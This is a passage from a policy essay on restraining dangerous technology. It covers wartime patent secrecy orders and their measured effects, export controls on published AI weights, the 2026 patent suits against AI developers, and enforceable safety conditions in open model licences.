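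The Navy and the Air Force asked for 281 of the 356 new orders. None applied to a private inventor working without government money. Over the five years to 2024, such inventors received 76 of the 674 new orders, or about 11%. The system therefore mostly protects technology that the government made or paid for. It could block publication of a private inventor's application for a dangerous microbe or a hacking tool, but outsiders can't tell how often it would, because the list of subjects is secret.

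American inventors can also publish up to a year before they apply for a patent, so an invention may already be in a journal by the time a reviewer sees the application. Nestor argues that a reform which took effect in 2013 weakened secrecy orders by extending this allowance, particularly for disclosures abroad. She wants to narrow the allowance for sensitive inventions and give inventors better notice of what might be sensitive. She also thinks that secrecy orders on private inventors may violate the constitutional protection of free speech, a question courts have hardly considered because few inventors sue.

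A secrecy order keeps the instructions hidden, but it also prevents the government from using the patent as a means of control. There is no patent while the order is in force, so nobody can sue a company that discovers the same method independently.

### 11,000 secret inventions

The best evidence on what secrecy achieves comes from the Second World War, when the patent office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders covering radar, cryptography, synthetic rubber and much else. In November 1945 it cancelled nearly all of them at once. Gross, an economist at Duke University, used this release to measure the effects of secrecy. He excluded atomic patents, which stayed secret after the war.

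Gross compared long secrecy with short secrecy, because comparing secret patents directly with open ones would have been misleading. Reviewers had picked out the more important inventions to keep secret, and later patents cited these more than one and a half times as often as typical patents of the same age and type. An invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one filed in 1945 was secret for only a few months. Gross measured how secret patents differed from open ones of the same type and year, and how that difference changed between 1940 and 1945. As a check, he looked at about 13,000 patents that officials had reviewed as applications and decided not to keep secret, and found no such pattern.

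Gross measured follow-on invention by citations from later patents. Among inventors without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive any citation than secret patents from 1940. They also received about 1.65 times as many citations, so the longer secrecy of the 1940 patents reduced their citations by roughly 40%. Government contractors' patents showed no detectable effect, perhaps because contractors could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers. Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the secret one. Later inventors cited both groups at similar rates, so secrecy delayed use of the ideas but did not end it.

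The patent office did not print citations before 1947, so Gross also traced new technical words. He found 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the title of a patent filed during the war, nearly 100 of them in secret patents. The stems that were kept secret longer appeared in fewer later patent titles.

Gross used the same words to look for leaks. If secret inventions had leaked, their vocabulary should have turned up in print during the war. He searched the full text of non-secret patents and Google's collection of scanned books. Until 1945, words from secret patents became no more common than words from open ones. In 1945, use of the words from secret patents jumped, and it stayed higher for at least a decade.

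To measure commercial use, Gross searched the product catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical company, for 572 new chemical terms. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues, but almost none of those from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the difference had disappeared. The evidence covers only one company, and its customers may have been able to buy substitutes elsewhere.

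Secrecy also changed what companies chose to work on. Gross's estimates imply that if all of a company's wartime applications in a field had become secret, it was 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the late 1940s than if almost none had. For companies with fewer than 20 patents before the war, the difference was 67 points. The effect lasted until at least 1960. Some of these companies may have kept inventing but held the results as trade secrets, though Gross thinks large companies would then have reacted more strongly than small ones, and they didn't.

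This finding about companies is the main addition in the 2022 version. The 2019 working paper, even after its 2020 revision, emphasised follow-on invention and commercial use, and it searched for leaks only in Google Books. The 2022 version also added the search of patent texts. The estimates for follow-on invention hardly changed.

### From wartime to peacetime

The evidence on leaks is weaker than the rest. If a word is missing from books, the public did not read about the invention, but a foreign government could still have known of it, since spies don't publish what they steal. The government was also censoring and classifying a great deal of other information until 1945, and Gross describes the secrecy orders as one part of these broader measures. Some of the words would probably have stayed out of print even without the orders.

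A peacetime programme would face different conditions. The patent office made about one application in 25 secret during the war, but only about one in 5,000 between 2005 and 2015. Wartime inventors had patriotic reasons to obey, and they could expect the secrecy to end with the war. A company that receives a secrecy order today can't plan on a similar end date, and its foreign competitors may be working on the same invention.

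Gross could also study only inventions that somebody tried to patent. A company that expects a secrecy order can choose not to apply, and a scientist can publish a paper without going through the patent office's reviewers. When officials discussed in August 1945 whether to continue the programme in peacetime, several feared that it would drive invention underground. If it did, a government that issued more orders might learn about fewer dangerous inventions.

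### Export controls and published work

Unlike secrecy orders, export controls generally stop applying once information is public. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, which cover technology with both civilian and military uses, people can send the contents of a patent or published patent application abroad without a licence, unless a secrecy order covers it. Software and technical information are also exempt if their owner has made them available to the public without restricting how people pass them on. Ordinary open-source code on a public website qualifies. The separate rules for military technology also exempt information in published patents.

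Oddly, an American company may need a licence to email a controlled design to one engineer abroad, but not to send anyone the same design once it has lawfully published it. The rule makes some practical sense, since a licence can't keep foreigners from reading what is already on the internet, and a broader rule would restrict scientific journals. But it also means that someone can sometimes avoid export controls by making the technology available to more people.

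The United States generally exempts published information from export controls, but it has made exceptions for some files that machines can run. Programmers who publish encryption code that uses non-standard methods must tell the government where it is. Since 2020, the exemption has not covered files posted online that a machine can use directly to make the frame of a gun. Officials have been less willing to restrict published AI models. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted published weights, and the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule.

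China proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft doesn't apply to technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. It also doesn't cover foreigners' access to Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. One stated aim is to prevent misuse, including by AI systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own.

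The Chinese draft treats new releases more strictly than the American rule does. A developer who wants to publish restricted technology as open source would still need a licence. But 玉渊谭天, an account affiliated with Chinese state television, said in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) that these licences would be automatic, so a company could export almost as soon as it reported. It added that two leading developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had already registered under interim rules and gone ahead with open-source releases and foreign licensing.

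Even if licences are granted automatically, the government learns about a release before it happens, and officials could later make licences harder to get. By July, AsiaOne reports, officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models. The draft would also prohibit exports of models of any size trained on what the government calls core data, according to 玉渊谭天. That rule is meant to protect Chinese data, but a model trained without any could still be very dangerous.

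### What each kind of publication gives away

Published patents, scientific papers, programs and model weights differ in how much work they leave to someone who wants to do harm.

| What is public | What a misuser gets | What a misuser still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Patent | A description of a method, and sometimes examples | Training, materials, know-how and a lot of trial and error |
| Scientific paper | A method with test results, often with data | Training, materials and practice |
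| Open code | A program that already works | A computer and some skill in using it |
| Open weights | A model that can do tasks and answer questions | Enough computing power, plus materials and laboratory skill for a physical weapon |

Scientific papers usually give a misuser more information than patents do. Scientists write papers so that colleagues can check and repeat the work, and reviewers ask for missing details. Papers also tend to appear sooner than patents. If the inventor has already described a method in a journal, the patent may add little to what a misuser can learn. It adds most when a company would otherwise have kept the method secret.

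Patents and papers leave readers to write the program themselves, and published code removes that step. One skilled programmer can write an attack tool that thousands of unskilled people then run. If a patent only described the tool, each of those people would have to find someone able to program it.

Open weights can be more useful than any document because a model responds to its user. Unlike a patent, a capable model may be able to explain why a particular attempt failed, and it can adapt instructions to the user's equipment. It could therefore supply some of the know-how that inventors leave out, and once its weights are public, nobody can recall them. Better models may also make old patents more useful to people who could not have followed them before. To remove dangerous documents from a model's training data, a developer would have to search patents as well as papers. The Pile, a large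 public collection of training text from 2020, includes the background sections of American patents but not their detailed instructions.

When someone patents a technology to control it, the danger of publishing the details depends on the field. A patent on a difficult biological method gives an amateur little help, but a well-equipped laboratory in a country where the patent doesn't apply might use the method within months. In software, the description can be nearly everything a reader needs, because they need no rare materials and can test each attempt in seconds.

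## Whether AI patents can restrain the developers who matter

A published software patent reveals so much about an AI method that an owner who wants to keep the method out of use has to be able to win in court. The most important defendants are the few companies that build the most capable models. Several patent owners sued such companies in 2026, apparently for ordinary commercial reasons, and their cases show how far an outsider can get with such a lawsuit.

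### Who owns AI patents

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, counts patents in families, each of which groups the applications for one invention in different countries. Its *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) reports that patent offices published 37,808 families on generative AI (systems that produce content such as text, images and code) in 2025, twice as many as in 2024. They published more than 435,000 families on AI of all kinds. These figures include applications that no office has granted, so owners have far fewer patents they can enforce.

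Inventors in China produced more than 43,000 of the roughly 56,700 generative-AI patent families published in 2024 and 2025, or about 76%. But Chinese applicants file most of their patents only in China. Of all the families published in 2025, about 9% included a filing in a second jurisdiction, so most of China's patents can't restrain an American laboratory. The House bill on Chinese-held patents would make some of the rest unenforceable.

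Most of the largest owners of AI patents are not leading AI developers. The Japanese investment and telecommunications company SoftBank comes first with 2,985 patent families, nearly all published in 2025, followed by Tencent, Ping An and Baidu. State Grid, a Chinese electricity utility, has more than Google's parent company, Alphabet. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not among the top 25. OpenAI had 35 filings worldwide as of late 2025, mostly on product features, and the World Intellectual Property Organization thinks it relies on trade secrets and speed. PatentVest, which sells patent analysis, found nothing in OpenAI's portfolio on model architecture, pre-training or alignment, so OpenAI could hardly use these patents to stop a rival from copying its core methods.

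In 2019 Google received a US patent on the transformer, and it let its rivals build an industry on that design. Because it sells competing models, Google would have a better claim to an injunction than any activist. So the companies best placed to block others with AI patents are themselves racing to build the technology.

### Getting an AI patent and keeping it

Many AI methods are mathematics done on a computer, so the American rule against patenting abstract ideas is a serious obstacle. Courts apply a two-step test from the Supreme Court's 2014 *Alice* decision. They first ask whether a claim is directed to an abstract idea. If it is, they ask whether the claim adds an inventive concept, meaning something more than an instruction to carry out the idea on an ordinary computer.

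In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), the Federal Circuit applied this test to patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and television broadcasts. It held that applying ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data is not patentable unless the inventor improves the machine learning itself. This would make it harder to patent, and then block, the use of standard AI tools to design pathogens, because what a model learns can be dangerous even when the method of learning is conventional.

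The patent office became more generous later that year. Google DeepMind had applied to patent a way to train a model on a new task while preserving its performance on earlier ones, by protecting the parameters that matter most to them. The office's appeal board called this an abstract idea. In September 2025 a review panel that included the office's new director, John Squires, overruled the board in *Ex parte Desjardins*, because the method improved how the model itself worked. The office then made the decision binding on its examiners, but it does not bind judges, so a court can still invalidate a patent granted under *Desjardins*.

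A patent holder can lose quickly in court. MITII, a Californian company, accused OpenAI of infringing four patents with its video generator Sora (ExParte, *Mitii Inc v. Openai Global LLC*). In May 2026 a federal court in California dismissed the case because the patents covered an abstract idea and had no inventive concept (Bloomberg Law, *Case*, 2026). According to PatSnap, the time from filing to dismissal in that court was 119 days.

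The outcome also depends on the judge. RPX's *California and Texas Courts Produce Near Simultaneous Conflicting Results* (2025) describes how an owner of targeted-advertising patents sued Samsung in Texas and Roku in a case that ended up in California. The Texas court upheld the patents under *Alice*, and a jury awarded $78.5 million. Eleven days after the Texas ruling on *Alice*, the California judge applied the same test and struck down the patents asserted there.

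So few AI patents have reached a decision that a survival rate would mean little, but the Federal Circuit has ruled against the owner in most of its eligibility cases since *Alice*. A patent that passes the eligibility test can still be invalid because the invention was already known or obvious. Challengers can argue this in court or before the patent office, though the office has refused to hear many challenges since 2025. A claim to one specific technical improvement is the most likely to survive, but a well-funded laboratory can usually find another way to get the same result.

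### The 2026 lawsuits

On 31 August 2026, Many Worlds 2T Innovations sued OpenAI in the Eastern District of Texas, a court popular with patent owners. *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation* (Quinn, 2026) reports that Many Worlds is asserting five patents. It seeks royalties for past and continuing use, plus enhanced damages, which punish deliberate infringement. Patent complaints often request an injunction too, but an owner that asks for continuing royalties is evidently willing to accept payment for continued use. The case is still at an early stage.

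On 12 November, Flinn AI Technologies, a little-known Texas company, filed separate suits against OpenAI and Anthropic in Delaware. Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents* reported the suit over Anthropic's model Claude. Attention, a calculation central to transformers, sets how strongly each part of a text affects the processing of the other parts.

*Flinn AI Technologies has sued OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) gives the most detailed account, but ChatGPT wrote it from the two complaints, so it is less reliable than a lawyer's summary. It says both cases concern the same five patents, all granted in 2025. The patents contain 1,080 claims, of which Flinn has so far relied on only a few. Besides attention, the accusations cover reasoning, memory, search, coding agents and image processing. Flinn says the companies neither took licences nor paid, and that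 they infringed wilfully, which would let a judge triple the damages. No court has ruled on whether the patents are valid or whether the companies infringed them.

The inventors, Steven Flinn and Naomi Moneypenny, began applying in 2015. One of their patents, *Iterative attention-based neural network training and processing* (Flinn and Moneypenny, 2025), may be among the five. They filed it in December 2024 as a descendant of a January 2016 application. American law lets inventors keep a family of applications open and write new claims years later, as long as the original description supports them. An owner can therefore write claims to cover what competitors have since started doing, which makes a family harder to design around than a single patent. The later patents still expire when the first one would, in this case around 2036.

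Flinn's applications are older than Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, but Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio published an attention method for machine translation in 2014. OpenAI and Anthropic will probably argue that such work made Flinn's claims already known or obvious.

The two plaintiffs are probably connected. Flinn personally owned the 2025 patent when the office granted it, but a 2024 publication with the same title names Manyworlds Inc. as the owner of Flinn and Moneypenny's application. Patent Leaderboard's *Steven Dennis Flinn* also lists 53 patents by Flinn for that company. A shared name and similar subjects don't prove common ownership, because Manyworlds could have sold some of its patents to an unrelated company.

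Non-profit institutions are suing as well. The University of Tennessee Research Foundation, which licenses the university's inventions, sued Anthropic in July over patents on neural networks inspired by neuroscience. The suit was thought to be the first patent case against Anthropic, according to Brittain at Reuters. The foundation wants damages and an order against further infringement (The Sociable, 2026). MIT has filed three suits since May, two against Microsoft and one against Amazon. *Should we expect a wave of AI patent cases?* (Robert, 2026) quotes a patent litigator who expects a wave of AI and data-centre cases like the one that followed the internet boom. In May, one patent owner also sued five smaller developers of speech and customer-service tools over a single neural-network patent (Weld, 2026, *5 AI Cos. Sued Over Neural Network Patent In Delaware*).

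People who do want to halt advanced AI have gone to court without patents. On the day Flinn sued, a group of non-profits asked a court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing frontier AI further, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) says the non-profits rely on California's unfair competition law and quote the companies' executives on the risk of catastrophe. That law doesn't require them to own an invention, and the order they want would cover dangerous development by any method. No court has ruled on their case either.

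### Why a win usually ends in payment

Since *eBay*, patent owners that make no products have rarely won injunctions. Christopher Seaman, a law professor, examined decisions from 2006 to 2013 and found that courts granted about 73% of requests for a permanent injunction from patent owners who had won their cases, but only 16% of those from firms whose business was asserting patents. The difference follows from the *eBay* test. A court can order an infringer to pay the fee that a licensing firm lost, but it can't easily put a price on the customers and reputation that a manufacturer can lose when a rival infringes.

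The US government wants courts to grant these firms injunctions more often. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2026), which the patent office joined, argued in the *Collision* case that patents are unique and hard to value, so money may not repair the harm from infringement, even when the owner only licenses its patents. It warned that denying injunctions solely because an owner is willing to license would risk creating a system of compulsory licences.

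Collision still didn't get its injunction. ip fray's *Judge Gilstrap denies injunction against Samsung, but accepts NPE’s “design-win” argument* (2026) found no sign that the government's filing had changed the result. The filing barely addressed the balance of hardships and the public interest, the two factors on which Collision lost. According to Bloomberg Law's *Samsung Dodges Injunction Bid in $445 Million Patent Dispute* (2026), Collision had not identified the hardship it would suffer without an injunction. An activist would also struggle to show hardship, because its own business would lose nothing if the infringement continued, so it would have to argue that the harm to everyone else should count.

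Other patent owners fail earlier, when they ask for a preliminary injunction. In 2024 a Texas judge refused to grant VidStream one against X, formerly Twitter, because VidStream made no products and hadn't shown that money would be inadequate compensation (RPX, *Preliminary Injunction Denied in Long-Running, Resuscitated Media Delivery Case*, 2024).

The University of Tennessee's foundation may have a better chance of winning an injunction than these firms. In *eBay*, the Supreme Court gave university researchers as an example of patent owners who might reasonably prefer to license their patents and still deserve an injunction. In 2007 a Texas court granted one to CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, over a Wi-Fi patent.

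An injunction also may not take effect immediately. In *Broadcom v. Qualcomm*, the court let Qualcomm keep selling some infringing chips to existing customers for more than a year, while paying royalties, so that phone makers could adapt. A court that stopped a widely used AI model would have similar reasons to allow a delay, and the laboratory could use that time to design around the patent.

Suppose a patent owner that makes no products has a 50% chance of passing the *Alice* test, a 60% chance of surviving other attacks on the patent and a 50% chance of proving infringement. Its chance of winning the case is then 15%. If courts grant an injunction in 16% of such wins, the chance of a halt is 2.4% and the chance of winning only money is 12.6%. The first three figures are guesses, but winning only money is about five times as likely as a halt whatever their values.

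### What an outsider can detect

The owner also has to discover the infringement, and how hard that is depends on what the patent covers.

| Patented invention | What an outsider can examine |
|---|---|
| A feature that users see, such as memory of earlier chats | The product itself |
| The structure of a model | The weights and code, if the developer publishes them; otherwise its papers and public statements |
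| A training method | The developer's papers and what former employees disclose |
| A chip | The chip, after buying one and taking it apart |

Publishing a hardware design carries the same risk of a lawsuit as publishing open-source code. MIT's latest case against Microsoft concerns Adams Bridge, a component used in Microsoft's data centres. Its design is open source, so MIT's engineers could compare it with the patent without Microsoft's help. A safety activist would probably care most about training methods, but closed laboratories now publish few details of those.

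### An American laboratory

A patent owner can sue an American laboratory in US courts and collect damages, but the complaint must contain enough facts to make infringement plausible. Flinn's complaints cite both companies' acknowledgments that at least some of their models use transformers. If a case survives early motions to dismiss, the court can order the laboratory to hand over code and internal documents. An owner can therefore sometimes prove that a laboratory used a secret training method, but only after finding enough public evidence to sue.

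Stopping the laboratory is harder. A patent case can easily take two years to reach trial, and by then the laboratory will probably have replaced the accused model. An injunction would cover the new model only if it infringed in essentially the same way, and the laboratory can use those two years to develop an alternative to the patented invention.

A large developer can also afford to pay a large verdict or settlement. On the day the Tennessee foundation filed its complaint, a judge approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of a copyright class action, according to Brittain. That is more than three times the *Collision* verdict, and the settlement did not stop Anthropic from developing new models. A start-up might not survive a demand of that size. Patent suits could therefore drive out small developers and leave the market to the laboratories that activists fear most.

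### A Chinese laboratory that publishes its weights

Open-weight models are easy to inspect. An engineer can download Kimi K3 and compare its structure with a patent's claims line by line. Chinese developers have also tended to publish more about their training methods than the leading American laboratories have.

An American patent on a training method doesn't cover training in China. US law lets a patent owner block imports of goods made abroad by a patented process, but the Federal Circuit held in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) that this rule covers physical goods, not information. A file of weights is probably information, so a Chinese laboratory could train a model in China and let Americans download it without infringing the patent. An American company could do the same by training its models in a country where the owner has no patent.

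A patent on a model's structure, or on a way of running it, is more useful because anyone who runs the model in the United States infringes it. The owner could sue the Chinese laboratory for knowingly encouraging infringement, but a company with few American assets could ignore the judgment. Suing the American cloud companies that offer the model would be more practical. A few successful suits could make the model expensive or awkward for American businesses to use, but they would not stop development in China or use in most of the world.

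An owner would need a Chinese patent to stop the laboratory itself. Chinese courts normally order infringers to stop without applying anything like the *eBay* test, so in principle a Chinese patent offers more control than an American one. But the owner would have had to apply in China as well, and a court there is unlikely to shut down a leading national AI project for a foreign activist. Chinese companies, universities and state bodies own most of the relevant patents, and the Chinese government has more direct ways to restrain a laboratory than having a state-owned patent holder such as State Grid sue it.

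### Import bans and downloads

The US International Trade Commission (ITC) can order customs officers to keep infringing products out of the country. It can't award damages, but it attracts patent owners who want a ban because the Federal Circuit ruled in 2010 that it doesn't have to apply the *eBay* test. The ITC must still consider how an order would affect the public, and the president can veto the order within 60 days.

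The owner must also show that an American industry connected with the patent exists. Making a product counts, and so can substantial investment in research or licensing. An activist who made nothing and refused to license anyone would probably fail to meet this requirement.

Import bans don't cover downloads of model weights. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a company had digital models of teeth sent from Pakistan to Texas, where it used them to make plastic aligners. The US International Trade Commission tried to block the transmissions, but the Federal Circuit ruled 2–1 that the Commission has power only over "articles", meaning material things. Model weights are also sent over the internet. Customs officers could in principle stop a robot with the model installed or a hard drive containing the weights, but people can use the model without importing either.

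A ban could do much more damage to hardware, because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips in American data centres. Onesta, a firm that makes no products, took a patent claim to the Commission in April 2025. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Waco Judge Enjoins Litigation of U.S. Patents in Germany* describes the claim as part of an apparent campaign against the chip companies Qualcomm and Nvidia. An order against a leading AI chip could slow all American laboratories at once, whatever methods they used. A president who wanted the United States to lead in AI would probably veto it for that reason.

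### A government

A patent owner has little chance of learning which methods an intelligence agency uses in a classified model. An owner who does find out can claim only compensation from the US government, which can also withhold the evidence. In *Crater v. Lucent*, a dispute over an underwater connector for fibre-optic cables, the government invoked the state-secrets privilege to keep documents out of court, and the Federal Circuit allowed this in 2005.

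Suing other governments is no easier. The Supreme Court ruled in 1999 that Congress had not validly authorized patent holders to sue American states for damages. A foreign government that trains and runs its models at home doesn't infringe an American patent. If it used the invention in the United States, it would often be immune from suit over its official acts.

### A person with a downloaded model

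Someone can run a small model on a home computer without sending anything to anyone. A website may record the download, but that record doesn't show whether the person ran the model or used the patented method.

American patent law covers private use, whereas Britain and Germany exempt private, non-commercial acts. Suing an American hobbyist would still make little sense, because patent law has no minimum award like the one in American copyright law. The damages might be a few dollars, while legal costs can reach hundreds of thousands. The American record industry could seek large minimum awards when it took action against tens of thousands of people for sharing music online from 2003 to 2008, but file sharing continued.

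Someone who rents computing power to run one of the largest open models leaves records with a cloud company. A patent owner can sue that company or demand the records in a lawsuit, but a criminal is likely to give a false name or rent abroad.

### A comparison with chip export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chips are easier to control than training methods because they are physical objects that very few companies can make, and a large data centre needs thousands of them. Officials can enforce the restrictions without proving which training method a laboratory uses, and they can prosecute smugglers. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, while an American patent applies to those chips only if someone brings them into the United States.

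Designing around a patent may take a few engineers some months. A laboratory that can't get chips because of export controls has to smuggle them, rent them abroad, buy weaker ones or find ways to use less computing power. Chinese developers have done all of these, so the controls have slowed them but not stopped them. Export controls also can't stop someone from running a small model at home. A patent owner can at least sue without waiting for officials to write a rule, but would still need a judge to order the developer to stop.

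## Whether open licences can carry enforceable safety conditions

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer control who runs the model, but can still attach conditions to the download. Several groups have designed licences that let anyone use, change and share an AI model as long as they don't use it to do harm. These licences need no patent and cost almost nothing to attach, but enforcing them is harder, partly because the developer may not own anything that a court would protect.

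### Responsible AI Licenses

The best-known licences with safety conditions are Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), which date from 2018. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), by Danish Contractor, Daniel McDuff and others, argued that licences could complement legislation by setting legally enforceable limits on the use of AI.

A typical RAIL licence lets anyone use, change and share a model but forbids certain uses. The 2022 licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, forbids using the model to break the law, harm children or give medical advice, among other things. People who pass on the model, or a version they have changed, must include the same restrictions in their own licence as an enforceable term and tell recipients about them. This resembles copyleft, except that they can otherwise choose their own terms and don't have to publish any code.

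In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) studied a website that assembles such licences from standard clauses. Ten restrictions are compulsory and 15 are optional. People created 308 licences with it between March 2024 and May 2025. They most often chose clauses on deception, lawbreaking and malware, and seldom chose those on warfare or on death and injury, so many of these licences don't specifically mention weapons. McDuff and colleagues think users found it hard to imagine a text model causing such harm.

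The same study covered 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, almost 650,000 of which had a licence. About 12% of the licensed models, or nearly 80,000, had RAIL-type terms, including Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma terms, and 61.5% had ordinary open-source licences. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) reported that about 40,000 software and model repositories had used restrictive licences of this kind by the end of 2023, and that their share of models had passed 20%. The number seems to have roughly doubled by spring 2025 while the share fell, though the two counts may not be strictly comparable.

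Some well-known developers have dropped use restrictions from their licences. DeepSeek put them on its V3 model but not on R1. The Allen Institute for AI removed them from its Dolma dataset, which let it release models trained on Dolma under Apache 2.0. Stability AI switched Stable Diffusion to an open-source licence and later switched back. McDuff and colleagues attribute such changes to uncertainty about clauses that nobody has standardised or tested in court.

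### The open-source objection

RAIL licences are not open source, because the Open Source Definition forbids restrictions on fields of use. McDuff and colleagues accept this and say they use the name OpenRAIL to distinguish their licences from open-source ones. They also say they want use restrictions to be optional.

The practical objections are more serious. Kate Downing, an open-source lawyer, argued in 2023 that AI licensing can't balance openness with responsibility, and that vague bans are unworkable. The Stable Diffusion licence forbids using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", which arguably rules out a cartoonist using it to mock a politician. A company's lawyers can't say for certain whether a product complies with such a clause, so they may tell the company to choose a model without one. Restrictions also accumulate. A programmer who combines four components,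 each with its own list of restrictions, has to obey all four lists, and can't combine any of the components with code under the GNU General Public License, which forbids further restrictions.

The licences' designers reply that standard wording would reduce the confusion, and the engineering association IEEE has since published a standard. But using the same vague word in every licence does not make its meaning clearer. A ban on making chemical or biological weapons is much clearer, because treaties and criminal laws already deal with those weapons. But such a ban mostly forbids what is already a crime, and clauses that go further than the law tend to be vague.

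Supporters of such licences, writing in The Conversation, admitted that a licence is only as effective as its enforcement. They expected developers to send warning letters and threaten lawsuits, as music companies do to discourage piracy, though this doesn't stop it. Misuse of a model can be harder to detect than piracy, because a music company can find and recognise a pirated song online, while someone can use a downloaded model to design a weapon in private. McDuff and colleagues say that tools for detecting violations are "severely lacking". Existing scanners can sometimes detect a licensed model inside a product, but they can't show what its owner uses it for.

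### Copyleft AI with Trusted Enforcement

Cason Schmit, Megan Doerr and Jennifer Wagner tried to solve the enforcement problem in an article in *Science* in 2023. They called their plan Copyleft AI with Trusted Enforcement, or CAITE. Schmit and Wagner explained it for general readers in Undark's *To Ingrain AI Ethics, We Should Get Creative About Copyrights*. It would work as follows:

1. Developers make their models and training datasets freely available to people who agree to ethical rules. Users might have to assess and disclose risks, label deepfakes or report cases of bias.
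2. The rules apply to anything that people build from the licensed work, as in copyleft.
3. Each developer gives its power to enforce the licence to a shared "quasi-governmental" body.
4. The body fines people who break the rules. It also publishes guidance, warns about harmful models or recalls them, and encourages whistleblowers and offenders to come forward.
5. Developers and people affected by AI revise the rules as new risks appear.

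Schmit and Wagner called the enforcement body a "troll for good". Like a patent troll, it would collect rights and sue people. Small developers that can't afford a lawsuit would benefit most from sharing the cost of enforcement.

They did not say who would sit on the body or where it would be based, but they did explain why developers might join. As more models and data came under the licence, a company that stayed out would lose access to more of them. That incentive is weak at first, when the shared collection is small, and it stays weak as long as good models are available on easier terms. A company that dislikes the rules needs only one permissively licensed model that is good enough, and permissive licences are far more common than restrictive ones.

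The plan also has to give the body a legal right to enforce the licence. A private organisation can't fine people who haven't agreed to its terms. It can claim a sum that a user agreed to pay for breaking the licence, but American courts won't enforce such a sum if it is really a penalty. Copyright would be a stronger basis if it covered the models, but developers could not give the body only their right to sue. In 2013 a federal appeals court ruled against Righthaven, a company that had acquired the right to sue over newspapers' articles but not ownership of the copyrights. Developers would have to transfer the copyrights themselves, as many programmers have done with the Free Software Foundation, or grant the body an exclusive licence.

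Congress could give the body power to impose fines, but the plan would then depend on the slow legislative process that Schmit and Wagner wanted to avoid. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have set up such a body.

### Viral and contextual copyleft

Ivan Vendrov and Nat Kozak had earlier proposed a "viral license" for AI safety, modelled on the GNU General Public License (GPL), whose copyleft terms people often call viral. The GPL has no central enforcer, so individual copyright owners have to sue. CAITE's main addition is pooled enforcement.

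*The case for contextual copyleft* (Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2025) proposes a Contextual Copyleft AI licence, which would extend the duties attached to code to any generative model trained on it. The licence is meant to give programmers more control over how companies use their code, encourage open-source AI and discourage companies from calling a model open while withholding important parts of it.

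This licence would not make a model safer by itself, because the duty to share would apply to dangerous and harmless models alike. Shanklin and colleagues concede that open-source AI carries a higher risk of misuse, and they consider regulation essential alongside the licence.

Enforcing the licence also depends on the company needing permission to train on the code. American copyright law allows some copying without permission, as fair use. In June 2025, two federal judges in California found that training on books was fair use in the cases before them. If courts reach the same conclusion about code, a company could lawfully train on it without following the licence.

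### Who owns the weights

A copyright licence has force because copying the work without permission is illegal. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), computer scientist Peter Henderson and law professor Mark Lemley argue that copyright probably does not protect model weights in this way.

The first argument concerns authorship. The US Copyright Office compares prompting an image generator to instructing a commissioned artist, and says the person who writes the prompt is not the author of the picture. Engineers who train a model have a similar role, since they choose the data and the method but not the individual numbers in the model.

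Even if a human did write the weights, copyright doesn't protect a process or method of operation, and weights are essentially instructions for turning an input into an output. A developer could reply that courts protect the ones and zeros of a compiled program, which are also unreadable, but Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler produces those from code a programmer wrote by hand.

They also reject two indirect ways of using copyright to control the weights. A developer might claim the weights as a compilation of its training data, but it usually doesn't own the data, and collecting whatever is on the internet takes little creativity. The developer probably owns copyright in the software that runs the model, but users can run the same weights with other programs.

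Courts have decided several related cases since then, but apparently no American court has ruled on copyright in weights. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed, in a case about a machine-made picture, that copyright requires a human author. The same month, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court decided a dispute over a model, owned by the video company Douyin, that turns images of people into comic-style pictures. According to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025), the court held that unfair-competition law protected the model but copyright law did not. OECD's *China's First AI Model Infringement Case* (2026) describes this as the first Chinese case to protect a model's structure and parameters in this way. The defendant was a rival app company, so the ruling gives a developer much less help against a user who breaks a safety condition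 but doesn't compete with it.

European courts have considered whether model weights contain copies of other people's work. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reports that a Munich court found OpenAI responsible for song lyrics that its models had memorised, while the British High Court ruled that Stability AI's model was not an "infringing copy" of Getty Images' photographs. A songwriter's rights in memorised lyrics would not give the developer any rights in the rest of the weights. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) found that developers and lawyers had not agreed on whether ordinary open-source licences can govern weights at all.

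### Relying on contract

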